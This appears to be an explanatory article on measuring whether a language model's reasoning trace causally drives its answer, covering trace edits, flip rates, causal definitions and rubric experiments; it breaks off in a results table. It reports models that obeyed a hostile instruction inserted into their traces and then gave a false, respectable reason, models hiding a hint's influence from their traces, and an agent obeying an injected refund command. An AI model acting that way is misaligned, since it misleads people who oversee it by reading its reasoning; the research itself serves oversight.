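# Output change as evidence that a language model's reasoning causes its answer

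## Editing a model's reasoning and watching the answer

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before its final answer. To test whether this text helps produce the answer, researchers edit it, keep the question and the model the same, and check whether the answer changes. Interpreting the result is the hardest part, and it helps to know how a model generates a trace.

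A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Trace and answer come out of the same loop. Nothing removes the question in the meantime, so when the model reaches the answer it still has the question in view, along with everything it has written since. With Q for the question, T for the trace and A for the answer, the probability of a whole response splits in two:

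P(T, A | Q) = P(T | Q) × P(A | Q, T)

Most of the difficulty comes from the Q in the last factor. If the answer depended only on the trace, that factor would be P(A | T). But in ordinary models, the answer's tokens can also draw directly on the question's tokens, as Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CASE*.

A causal graph of the process therefore has three arrows: from question to trace, from trace to answer, and directly from question to answer. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the two arrows into the answer for each model and task, and found that one model can use different ones on different problems. When they replaced the numbers in GPT-3.5-turbo's traces with random digits, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 74.2% to 1.8%. The same change lowered its accuracy on additions of six-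 and nine-digit numbers only from 78.2% to 76.4%. The model had written out its working in both cases, but as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, writing the reasoning before the answer does not make it a cause of the answer.

The trace may matter on hard problems because a model can do only limited computation in a single pass. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that writing down partial results lets a model take as many steps as the problem needs. It may not need to do this on an easy problem.

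### Three boxes of pens

Suppose a model is asked how many pens there are in 3 boxes of 4 pens plus 5 loose pens. It writes "3 × 4 = 12", then "12 + 5 = 17", and answers 17. An experimenter then changes the 12 in the first step to 14 and has the model continue from there. If the model uses the edited step, it adds 5 to 14 and answers 19, but if it goes back to the question and recomputes, it answers 17.

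The causal notation for such an intervention is do(T = t′), where t′ is the edited trace. The "do" means that the experimenter set the text rather than waiting for the model to write it. This matters because if a model writes 14 without intervention, the question was probably already hard for it, and that difficulty could explain a wrong answer even if the written number had no effect.

In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small models from scratch to solve arithmetic problems of the form a × b − c or a × b + c in two steps, then overwrote the intermediate number. They call the reasoning stepwise when the answer depends only on the written step, and skip-step when it depends only on the original problem. Models learned stepwise reasoning when the number of wrong intermediate steps in their training data was below a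 threshold, and skip-step reasoning when it was well above that threshold.

Note that 17 is the right number of pens. A model can look bad on this test by being good at arithmetic.

The same graph allows a cleaner separation of the two routes. The trace stands between question and answer, which makes it what statisticians call a mediator. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the question's effect on the answer passes through the trace and how much bypasses it. Suppose a second question has 6 loose pens and its trace ends in 18. If the model gets the old question with the new trace, any change in its answer is the indirect effect, which runs through the trace. If it gets the new question with the old trace, any change is the direct effect. The paper's own pairs were less tidy. In one pair, the first question asked whether Poseidon is similar to the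 god Vulcan, and the second asked the same about Neptune. GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when it got a counterfactual trace of this kind.

### Kinds of edit

Changing a number is one of several ways to edit the reasoning. The table shows the common ones applied to the pens trace, "3 × 4 = 12. 12 + 5 = 17."

| Edit | What the model then has in front of it |
|---|---|
| Truncate | "3 × 4 = 12." |
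| Delete a step | "12 + 5 = 17." |
| Insert an error | "3 × 4 = 14." |
| Paraphrase | "Three boxes of four make a dozen. Five more make seventeen." |
| Replace with filler | "... ... ..." |
| Reorder | "12 + 5 = 17. 3 × 4 = 12." |
| Resample | A new first step in the model's own words, perhaps "4 + 4 + 4 = 12." |

Lanham and colleagues used truncation, inserted mistakes, paraphrase and filler to rule out different ways a reasoning trace could mislead. Truncation and inserted mistakes test whether the model had already settled on its conclusion before the reasoning appeared. Filler tests whether the model benefits only from having more tokens to compute over. Paraphrase tests whether the model hides information in its choice of words.

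Later papers use more kinds of edits. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) use seven, including a paragraph of unrelated Wikipedia text, an invented mathematical fact and random characters that make up a third of the step. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that deletions and inserted errors change the information in the trace as well as its role, so they shuffle the steps but leave each one intact. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) have the model write the replacement itself. They call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text at that point and off-policy otherwise, as "3 × 4 = 14" would be for any model that can multiply.

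### Ways to read the result

After the edit the experimenter still has to get an answer out of the model, and the choice of method can decide the outcome.

One option is to leave the later steps unchanged. In the pens case, the trace then reads "3 × 4 = 14. 12 + 5 = 17," which contradicts itself and ends with the old answer. If the model answers 17, it may have ignored the trace or copied the end of it. Lanham and colleagues avoided this problem in their paraphrase test by not rewording the whole trace, because the final steps nearly always contain the answer and would have led trivially to the same one.

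Another method is to cut the trace at the edit and let the model continue. Von Recum and colleagues did this at points from 10% to 90% of the way through a trace, generating eight continuations for each edited trace. This comes closest to how models run in practice, but it lets the model correct the edit. A continuation that begins "wait, let me check" can end at 17 because the inserted 14 prompted the check. The reasoning models they tested mostly did recover, so counting only final answers would have missed much of what the edits did.

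The experimenter can also ask for the answer immediately after the edit, with no further reasoning. The model then has no chance to repair the edit, and if the answers are a short list of options, the experimenter can read their probabilities directly. But *Thought Anchors* (2025) points out that a model cut off early never writes a sentence that always appears late in the trace, even if the answer depends on it. *Thought Anchors* therefore runs 100 full continuations with a given sentence in place and 100 without it, and compares the final answers.

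### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer after the edit differs from the answer before it. It is easy to understand but rather coarse. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) describe an answer whose probability drops from 0.95 to 0.85. An experimenter who records only the most likely answer would count no flip. But if that answer is 17 and all the remaining probability is on 19, the edit has tripled the chance of 19, from 0.05 to 0.15.

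A finer measure is the change in the log-probability of the original answer, here ln 0.95 − ln 0.85, or about 0.11. Yu and colleagues use a score of this type. They take the average log-probability per token of the original answer given the original trace, then subtract the same quantity averaged over several shuffled traces.

Where there are several possible answers, one can compare the whole distribution before the edit, P, with the distribution after it, Q. The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

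KL(P‖Q) = Σₖ P(k) log [P(k) / Q(k)]

The sum runs over the possible answers k. It is zero when the distributions match and has no upper limit. Swapping P and Q generally gives a different number. For the example above, the sum is about 0.05. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares P and Q each with their average, which makes it symmetric. It stays between 0 and 1 if the logarithms are base 2.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that KL divergence measures how far a model's answers shift, but not whether they move towards a particular target. Flip rate has the same limitation. If the original answer is 17 and the edited trace implies 19, a change to 23 counts as a full flip just as a change to 19 does, even though it shows only that the edit disrupted the model.

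Essays and advice are harder still to compare, because there is no short list of possible answers to assign probabilities to. Researchers can have a second model sort the outputs into categories, then count how often the category changes, which is similar to a flip rate. Or they can convert each text into a vector with an embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together, and take the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Macar and colleagues use that cosine to decide whether a resampled sentence means the same as the one it replaced, and the same calculation can compare two final answers. Researchers must judge how large a drop in similarity counts as a changed answer.

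### Answers that change without an edit

Models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. If a model gives the answer 17 in 80% of runs and 19 in the other 20%, two runs disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Comparing one run before an edit with one run after it, repeated many times, would therefore give a flip rate of about 32% even if the edit had no effect.

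A model's answer can vary between runs without any edit, so the flip rate after an edit needs to be compared with a baseline from pairs of unedited runs. If a model answers 17 in 80% of unedited runs and 19 in the other 20%, two unedited runs will disagree 32% of the time. An edit that moves the model to an even split between 17 and 19 produces a flip rate of 50%, and only the 18 percentage points above the baseline count as evidence that the edit had an effect. Subtracting the baseline can still mislead, because an edit that makes the model answer 17 every time produces a flip rate of 20%, below the baseline, although it has clearly changed the model's behaviour. Comparing the distributions of answers with and without the edit detects this change.

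One way to limit the problem is to choose questions with stable answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and took 100 samples per question in each condition. One expected name, such as Einstein, appeared in over 99% of unedited responses, so its absence after an edit is unlikely to be chance. Another way is to turn off random sampling so that the model always picks the most likely token, as Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) did in *Breaking the Chain*.

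That removes sampling randomness but not the model's sensitivity to wording. Yang and colleagues found that swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions flipped 14.9% of answers, while paraphrasing a sentence without intending to change its meaning flipped 14.1%. In 24 further comparisons on medical triage, 14 effects exceeded the noise from repeated sampling, but 12 of them could not be distinguished from the effects of paraphrases that changed a similar share of tokens. These edits were to questions rather than traces, but a trace is text in the same context window, so its wording probably affects answers too. Experiments that edit traces should include at least an unedited baseline.

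### Influence, faithfulness and plausibility

A change beyond the baseline is evidence that the trace causally influences the answer under some intervention. Calling the trace faithful is a stronger claim. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

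The pens example shows that a trace can influence an answer without being faithful. If the model answers 23 after reading "3 × 4 = 14", the trace has influenced the answer, but a further line reading "14 + 5", which equals 19, would not describe how the model got there. Nobody can observe the underlying process directly, so researchers estimate faithfulness through proxies, including output change, that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results of these proxies can vary across tasks and models.

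People can judge an explanation plausible without an experiment, which is part of the danger. Hao and colleagues inserted an instruction into the models' traces to leave Einstein out of their answers because he was human and the writer hated humans. When asked why he was missing, models that had obeyed typically gave a respectable reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction. They suggest that this may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it.

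People who want to correct a model need their edits to change its answer predictably. Somov and colleagues describe a doctor who fixes an item on a model's diagnostic checklist and a teacher who adjusts a score in its marking rubric. Both expect the final decision to reflect the change. Someone who counted 14 pens in the boxes and typed that number into the trace would expect the same. For that person, 19 is the right answer, and a model that goes back to the question and answers 17 has ignored the correction.

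People who supervise a model by reading its reasoning traces also need those traces to be faithful. They are looking for faulty steps or bad motives, but the trace may reveal neither if the model goes directly from question to answer without using the written reasoning.

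## What a changed or unchanged answer can prove

Most editing experiments treat a changed answer as evidence that the trace played a causal role, and an unchanged answer as evidence that it did not. Hao and colleagues state this rule for their own experiment, where an unchanged answer means that the trace "may be decorative rather than functional". The inference from a changed answer is nearly right, but the inference from an unchanged one is a mistake that philosophers of causation have known about for decades. How much the mistake matters depends on what else the model could have used to reach its answer.

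### Counterfactual dependence

An outcome counterfactually depends on an earlier event if both happened and the outcome would not have happened without the event. Lawyers call this the but-for test, as Halpern (2015) notes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. In the pens problem, the answer 17 depends on the written 12 if the model answers 17 after "3 × 4 = 12" and something else after "3 × 4 = 14".

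An event can pass this test and still be a poor explanation. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a customer-support agent (a model that can take actions) that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Without the step that issued the refund, there would have been no refund, so the outcome depends on that step. But it also depends on the decision one step earlier, which is what the developer needs to fix. The same problem can arise with the last line of a reasoning trace. If an experimenter changes "12 + 5 = 17" to "12 + 5 = 18" and the model answers 18, the model may only have copied the number from that line.

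Random sampling makes the test harder to define. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, requires only that the outcome might have been different if the event had been different. Taken literally, this makes a sampled answer depend on almost every word in the model's context, because the answer is sampled again after any change to the text. Experimenters therefore compare answer probabilities before and after the edit, which is a stricter test.

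On the usual view, dependence is sufficient but not necessary for causation. Mueller (2024) explains in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that intervention experiments on neural networks can therefore miss some real causes.

### How a cause can leave the answer unchanged

Suppose the model writes "3 × 4 = 12, so the boxes hold 12 pens" before it adds the 5 loose ones, and that it needs only one intact 12 to answer 17. If the experimenter changes either 12, say to 14, the model still has the other and answers 17. Testing one edit at a time would therefore suggest that neither number matters, even though the model got its 12 from nowhere else. This is overdetermination, which Mueller illustrates with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it.

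Preemption produces the same outputs through a different mechanism. Here the trace contains 12 only once, and the model normally reads it from there. If the number looks wrong, the model goes back to the question and multiplies 3 by 4 again. Changing the 12 to 14 triggers this recalculation, and the model still answers 17. In the unedited run, the model used the written 12 and did not recalculate. Similarly, in Halpern's version of the rock story, Suzy's rock hits the bottle first, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. The model's output may show the recalculation, which is explicit correction, or give no sign of it.

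Mueller writes about components inside networks, where researchers have already found preemption. Some attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, take over when an experimenter disables another head. Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and expected causes to usually add up, each leaving a small measurable effect. That is a reason to measure changes in probabilities as well as changes in the answer. Measuring probabilities only partly solves the problem, because when either of two causes can push a probability close to its ceiling alone, removing one barely lowers it.

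Even when each step in a chain depends on the one before it, the last step may not depend on the first. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker lives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but nobody would say that the boulder kept the hiker alive. Similarly, an inserted 14 can prompt the model to check its working, and the check leads it to answer 17, but it would have answered 17 without the error. Showing that step one affects step two, and that step two affects the answer, therefore does not show that step one affects the answer. The inference is safe if step one can affect the answer only through step two and can set step two to any value. The first condition rarely holds for a model that can still see the question and all its earlier text.

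### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Judea Pearl set out to define an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event, in a way that handles such cases. The definition needs a causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each that sets its value from the others. In Halpern's 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

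1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. There is another value x′, and some set W of other variables, such that setting X to x′ while freezing W at its actual values removes the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets conditions 1 and 2.

X can be several variables. W can be empty, and condition 2 is then the ordinary but-for test. Earlier versions of the definition also let W take values it did not have in the actual situation. Halpern removed that option because, he argued, what matters is what actually happened.

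In the trace with two 12s, the model still answers 17 when the first 12 is changed to 14, whether or not the second is held fixed. The first 12 is therefore not a cause on its own, and neither is the second. When both are changed to 14, the model answers 19, so the pair is the cause, and each 12 is what Halpern calls part of a cause. An experimenter should therefore edit every copy of a value together.

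Copies are harder to find when they are worded differently. A trace of 20 steps has over a million possible combinations of steps to edit, and Mueller accepts that nobody can test them all. One of Mueller's suggestions is to add causes as well as remove them. For example, a researcher could start with both numbers at 14, restore one of them to 12, and see whether the answer returns to 17. If it does, that 12 is enough by itself to produce the answer, which no single deletion could have shown.

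With the backup route, by contrast, the written 12 is a cause in its own right. The route was inactive in the unedited run, so condition 2 allows the experimenter to keep it inactive while changing the written 12 to 14. The model then has only the 14 to work with and answers 19. But editing the text cannot keep the backup inactive, because the damaged text activates it. The experimenter would have to hide the question once the trace exists, or disable whichever components do the recalculation. Either change makes the model different from the one people use.

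These verdicts also depend on which variables the researcher puts in the causal model. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started on its own. If the causal model has variables only for the lightning, the match and the fire, the lightning and the match are each part of a cause. If it also has variables that record whether the fire started from the lightning alone, the match alone or both, each is a full cause. The verdict on the two 12s changes in the same way if the researcher adds variables for which of them the language model used. Halpern considers this a feature, since someone who adds those variables evidently cares how the outcome came about. It is more of a problem for people who study language models, because they do not know the true equations and have to choose a causal diagram.

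Halpern concedes that no argument can prove a definition of causation right. Beckers defends a rival definition that removes arrows from the diagram instead of freezing variables, under which Suzy's throw is also a cause and Billy's is not. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) object in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* that such definitions give all-or-nothing verdicts, mostly assume a deterministic world and need a search that grows exponentially. Instead of searching for a suitable W, they average over many choices of W to give each candidate cause a score. Computing the score still requires a causal model from which the researcher can sample counterfactual outcomes.

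### Direct and indirect effects

The direct and indirect effects that Paul and colleagues compared follow definitions in Pearl (2013), *Direct and Indirect Effects*. Let q be the question with 5 loose pens and q′ the one with 6. T(q) is the trace the model writes for q, and A(q, t) is its answer to q when it has trace t. An answer scores 1 if it is 18 and 0 otherwise, and E is the average score over many runs.

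Total effect = E[A(q′, T(q′))] − E[A(q, T(q))]

Natural direct effect = E[A(q′, T(q))] − E[A(q, T(q))]

Natural indirect effect = E[A(q, T(q′))] − E[A(q, T(q))]

Pearl calls these effects natural because the trace takes the value it would have had anyway. To measure a controlled direct effect, the experimenter fixes the trace at a chosen text t and changes only the question, so the effect may vary with t. There is no controlled indirect effect, because no choice of text stops the question from directly affecting the answer. Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine, since a doctor can't give and withhold a drug from the same patient at the same time. They are easier to measure in language models, because an experimenter can run the same model on both questions.

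The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. The table gives the three effects for four simple models.

| The model answers 18 when | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| the trace implies 18 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| the question implies 18 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| either of them implies 18 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both of them imply 18 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Pearl proves that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from q′ back to q. In linear systems this reduces to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but a language model is not linear. A claim that some percentage of an effect "goes through the trace" therefore needs the direct, indirect and total effects to support it.

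An indirect effect can pass through a misleading trace. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When models switched to the hinted option, at least 80% of their traces did not mention the hint. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced such traces with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with one type of hint. Using mediation analysis, they also found that part of the hint's effect ran through traces that never mentioned it. They conclude that such traces, which many researchers would call unfaithful, may be incomplete without being unfaithful. That is a fair reading of some cases, but a supervisor checking the traces for the hint's influence would still have missed it.

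The size of the indirect effect also varies by task. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) reports a mediation score close to zero on almost all the items it tested from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On school word problems, the score tended to be higher when the arithmetic took more steps.

### The probability of necessity and sufficiency

When answers vary between runs, one can ask how often the trace makes the difference. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) as the probability that the outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it. For an original trace t and an edited trace t′:

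PNS = P(the answer is 17 under t, and is not 17 under t′)

Both halves refer to the same run, which is the difficulty, since any one run has only one of the two traces. Suppose the model answers 17 with probability 0.9 under the original trace and 0.6 under the edited one. Without further assumptions, Tian and Pearl's bounds are:

max[0, P(17 | do(t)) − P(17 | do(t′))] ≤ PNS ≤ min[P(17 | do(t)), P(not 17 | do(t′))]

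The lower bound is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The upper bound is the smaller of 0.9 and 0.4, so PNS lies between 0.3 and 0.4. Sorting the runs into four types shows why the bounds don't give a single value.

| What the run would give | Share if PNS is 0.3 | Share if PNS is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 under both traces | 60% | 50% |
| 17 only under the original | 30% | 40% |
| 17 only under the edited trace | 0% | 10% |
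| 17 under neither | 10% | 0% |

Both columns give 90% and 60%, so more runs cannot tell them apart. To settle on 0.3, the experimenter must assume monotonicity, which here means that the edit never turns another answer into 17. This assumption is unsafe because an obvious error can prompt a model to check its work and fix a mistake it would otherwise have left. Using the same random seed for both traces would produce matched pairs of runs, but the matching depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens, which has nothing to do with the model's reasoning. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows such bounds by using what is known about the causal structure.

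The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency can also differ. The probability of necessity is the chance that a run that reached 17 with the original trace would have missed it with the edited one. If the experimenter assigns the traces at random, this is PNS divided by 0.9, or between 0.33 and 0.44. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a run that missed 17 with the edited trace would have reached it with the original one. This is PNS divided by 0.4, or between 0.75 and 1. So the original trace would correct most of the runs that failed with the edited trace, although more than half of the runs that succeeded with the original trace would have succeeded with the edited one too.

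In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply these quantities to single reasoning steps. They estimate PNS as one minus the success rate after replacing a step, which is valid only if the original trace always succeeds. For the example above, this estimate would be 0.4, the top of the range. They then delete steps with low scores. On school word problems, this cut one model's average trace from 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. On problems from a hard mathematics competition, the average fell only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. A single edit seems most likely to hit a step the model doesn't need when the problem is easy.

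### Two mechanisms behind one flip rate

Even an exact value of PNS does not show how the trace influences the answer. Two models could both always answer 17 when the trace is unedited. One computes its answer from the question alone, but strange text in its context changes that answer 30% of the time. The other relies on the trace but corrects 70% of inserted errors. After the edit, both models change their answer in 30% of runs. PNS is exactly 0.3 for both, because its upper and lower bounds are equal when the original answer is certain.

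The difference matters to anyone who supervises a model by reading its trace. More runs of the same edit won't be enough to tell the two models apart. A less noticeable error should raise the flip rate of the model that relies on the trace, because that model will catch fewer such errors, and should if anything mislead the other model less. Checking whether the new answers are mostly the implied 19 or scattered also helps.

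Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, found a gap of this kind in Qwen3-4B. They gave the model chains of two to six lookups among made-up names, so that each altered step implied one known new answer. Editing the text of a step produced that answer in 88.2% of cases. When they instead left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activations at that step with ones from a run in which the step had the other value, the model gave the new answer in 76.9% of cases. They conclude that text edits overstate how often the original computation uses a step, because the model may simply reread the altered text. Some of the gap may instead come from the limits of the internal method, which reached only 83% when they applied it to the underlying fact in the prompt, though the two interventions still clearly measure different things.

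### When an edit should change the answer

An unchanged answer is evidence against reliance on the trace only if a model that relied on the trace would have changed its answer. For the edit from 12 to 14, five conditions must hold for this to be true.

1. The rules of the task must lead from the edited trace to a different answer. If the question is whether there are more than 10 pens, both 17 and 19 give "yes", and a model that follows the edit perfectly will show no change.
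2. The rest of the trace must not restore the old value. A later "so the boxes hold 12 pens" would do so, and so would earlier steps from which the model can work out the 12 again. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that cutting a trace just before the step where the answer's probability jumped could leave enough text for the model to reach the same answer.
3. The question must not give the model better evidence than the trace does, unless the model has instructions to prefer the trace. "3 boxes of 4 pens" is better evidence than an unexplained 14.
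4. The model must be able to compute the consequence. Almost any model can add 14 and 5, but one that accepts an altered number and then fails at a long multiplication will give neither the old answer nor the implied one. Access to a calculator can remove this problem.
5. The edit must change nothing else. "3 × 4 = 14" changes a number, but it also makes the text look unreliable, and other edits take away information that the model needs.

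The pens edit fails the third condition and probably the fifth, which is why the answer 17 was so hard to interpret.

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose that when all five conditions hold, a model that relies on the trace answers 19 in 90% of runs and 17 in the rest, while a model that ignores the trace answers 19 in 5% and 17 in 95%. An answer of 17 is then 9.5 times as likely from the model that ignores the trace, so it is good evidence that the model being tested does so. Now suppose the error is easy to spot, so the model that relies on the trace corrects it and answers 17 in 70% of runs. The ratio falls to about 1.4, which makes an unchanged answer almost useless as evidence. An answer of 19 is still six times as likely from the model that relies on the trace, down from 18 times. A change to the implied answer can therefore be informative even in a rather poor experiment,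 but an unchanged answer is informative only in a good experiment.

### Two senses of "should"

The five conditions predict what a model would do if it relied on its trace, which is different from what a good reasoner ought to do. A good reasoner who can see that there are 3 boxes of 4 pens ought to reject the 14 and answer 17, but a model that relies on its trace would answer 19. Researchers who write that an answer "should" change do not always say which of the two they mean.

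In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) describe an ideal causal chain in which the question determines the trace, the trace determines the answer, and the question has no direct influence on the answer. They test for it by randomising the written steps, much as Bao and colleagues did. GPT-4's accuracy on multiplication fell from 81.6% to 4.0%, so they classed its reasoning there as the ideal chain. On addition, accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.4%, so they classed the trace as an explanation of an answer the model had already reached. These classifications may well describe what GPT-4 relied on, but the ideal chain is an odd standard for good reasoning because it rates a model lower for adding correctly despite randomised steps.

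Fu and colleagues do have a reason to distrust the direct route from question to answer. When they added a line to the question suggesting a wrong answer, GPT-4's accuracy on addition fell to 82.6%. The direct route had helped the model answer correctly despite a faulty reasoning trace, but it also allowed a wrong suggestion to affect the answer, so whether the question's direct influence is a fault depends on what the question contains.

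The lookup experiment has the opposite problem. The prompt contained the true fact at every step, so a careful reader would have noticed that the edited step contradicted it. Qwen3-4B followed the edit in 88.2% of cases, which counts as high reliance on the trace but also as poor fact-checking.

The two senses of "should" agree in some experiments. If the number of pens in the boxes came from a tool and appears nowhere in the question, even an excellent reasoner has to use the number in the trace. A model instructed to treat the trace as authoritative should also answer 19 in both senses. In other experiments, researchers need to choose between the senses. Someone deciding whether traces are useful for supervision needs the predictive sense, and for them a low flip rate is a bad sign even if the model's answers are excellent.

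### The view that reasoning is mainly latent

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that a model reasons mainly in its latent states, the internal activations that carry intermediate results from one step to the next. On this view, the written trace is a partial report of the reasoning, though it may sometimes affect those states. Wang compares this with two rival views. One is that models reason mainly through the written trace, and the other is that reasoning gains come mostly from extra computation, whatever its form. As evidence for the extra-computation view, Wang cites experiments in which meaningless filler tokens preserved much of the benefit of a written trace on some tasks.

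Wang asks anyone who favours the written trace to hold the amount of computation fixed and change only the meaning of the visible steps. Changing a relevant step should then systematically change the answer, and an equal amount of text without that meaning should not have the same effect. The model's commitment to an answer should also follow the written steps, and not regularly appear in the latent states before them. An ordinary flip-rate experiment tests only whether changing a relevant step changes the answer. Wang's proposed design adds matched controls for both text edits and latent-state interventions, and a condition with extra computation alone.

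In Wang's comparison, the best approach varied by task. Methods that act on latent states did best on school word problems, leading the nearest rival by 1.9 percentage points when using the same amount of compute. Methods that act on the written trace led by 2.3 points on questions where the model had to follow a written search plan. Extra computation led by 3.4 points on harder mathematics, and no approach was clearly best at writing code. Wang therefore proposes latent reasoning as a default assumption rather than a law, and would give it up if well-controlled edits to the text repeatedly had more influence than matched interventions on latent states.

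These margins are small, and the effects of text and latent states are hard to separate. A written 12 can affect the answer only by changing the activations of the model that reads it, so every successful text edit is also an intervention on latent states. Finding the answer 17 in those states before the model writes "12" would show that the model didn't need to write the number to reach its answer. It wouldn't show that the written number has no effect, because the same model could still answer 19 if the text were changed to "3 × 4 = 14".

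## Experiments where the correct new answer can be computed

Changing 12 to 14 in the pens problem leaves a model with two defensible answers, 19 from the trace and 17 from the question. Researchers can remove much of this ambiguity by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule determines the final decision from the intermediate steps. For example, if a grade is defined as the number of rubric items marked True, changing one mark changes the correct grade, and counting the True marks gives the new one. Somov and colleagues used tasks like this in *Breaking the Chain*, which tested 12 openly available models on four benchmarks.

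### From rubric to grade

In each task, the model writes an intermediate structure m, such as a filled-in rubric, and then a decision y. A deterministic function C computes the decision that any structure implies.

| Benchmark | What the model writes first | What C does |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem: grade a student's chemistry answer | A rubric with True or False beside each item | Adds up the items marked True |
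| AVeriTeC: check a real-world claim | A checklist of questions marked True or False | Turns the marks into "Supported" or "Refuted" |
| TabFact: check a statement about a table | A query in a small formal language | Runs the query on the table |
| CRUXEval: run a short Python function | The value of each variable at each line | Works out the return value from those values |

The experiment then goes as follows.

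1. The model reads the task and writes m and y.
2. The experimenters edit m to get m*, and compute C(m*), the counterfactual target.
3. They show the model the original task again, with m* already in place as the start of its own reply.
4. The model writes only a new decision, y*.
5. The experimenters check whether y* equals C(m*).

If the model's original structure matches the one in the dataset, the experimenters introduce an error into it, for example by switching one mark. If the original structure is wrong, they replace it with the correct one.

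In one RiceChem case, a student had explained why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. The rubric had eight items. With mⱼ equal to 1 for an item marked True and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ for the item's weight, the grade is

C(m) = Σⱼ wⱼmⱼ

Each item in this example is worth one point. Qwen-3 8B marked seven items True and gave a grade of 7. The experimenters then changed its mark on one item, correctly relating potential energy to ionization energy, from True to False. That left six items marked True, and the model gave a grade of 6. If the changed item had been worth two points, the correct grade would have fallen from 8 to 6.

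Under the prompt's rules, the grade equals the number of items marked True, so a model that still gives a 7 because the student's answer really was good breaks those rules. The pens problem had no such rule. The model must also give its decision immediately, so it cannot first object to the edit or correct it in writing.

Somov and colleagues illustrate a correction with a weaker answer from another student. Qwen-3 8B first gave it 6 points. When they replaced the model's rubric with the correct one, which has two items marked True, the model changed its grade to 2. They describe the model's first rubric as supporting a 6, but the rubric they print has only four items marked True, so the model's grade did not match its rubric even before the edit.

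### Scoring the answers

Somov and colleagues measure this kind of mismatch separately from the response to an edit.

F_ID = share of cases in which y = C(m)

F_Strong = share of cases in which y = C(m) and y* = C(m*)

Gap = F_ID − F_Strong

They also report F_OOD, the share of cases in which y* = C(m*), whether or not the model was consistent before the edit. "OOD" stands for "out of distribution" (the edited text), and "ID" stands for "in distribution" (the model's own text).

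The gap is the share of cases in which the model was consistent before the edit and inconsistent after it. This share can be large even if editing makes no difference, so it does not reliably measure the damage done by the edit. Suppose a model decides only from the rubric but miscounts one rubric in five at random. Its F_ID and F_OOD are both 0.80, its F_Strong is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, and its gap is 0.16. Something like this seems to happen with Qwen-3 32B on RiceChem. The model scores 0.85 on its own rubrics and 0.86 on edited ones, yet its gap is 0.10. Comparing F_ID with F_OOD avoids the problem.

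The averages below are for the standard prompt, with gaps calculated before rounding. The TabFact and CRUXEval averages leave out Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen-3 14B and Qwen-3 32B.

| Benchmark | Models averaged | F_ID | F_OOD | F_Strong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 12 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| AVeriTeC | 12 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
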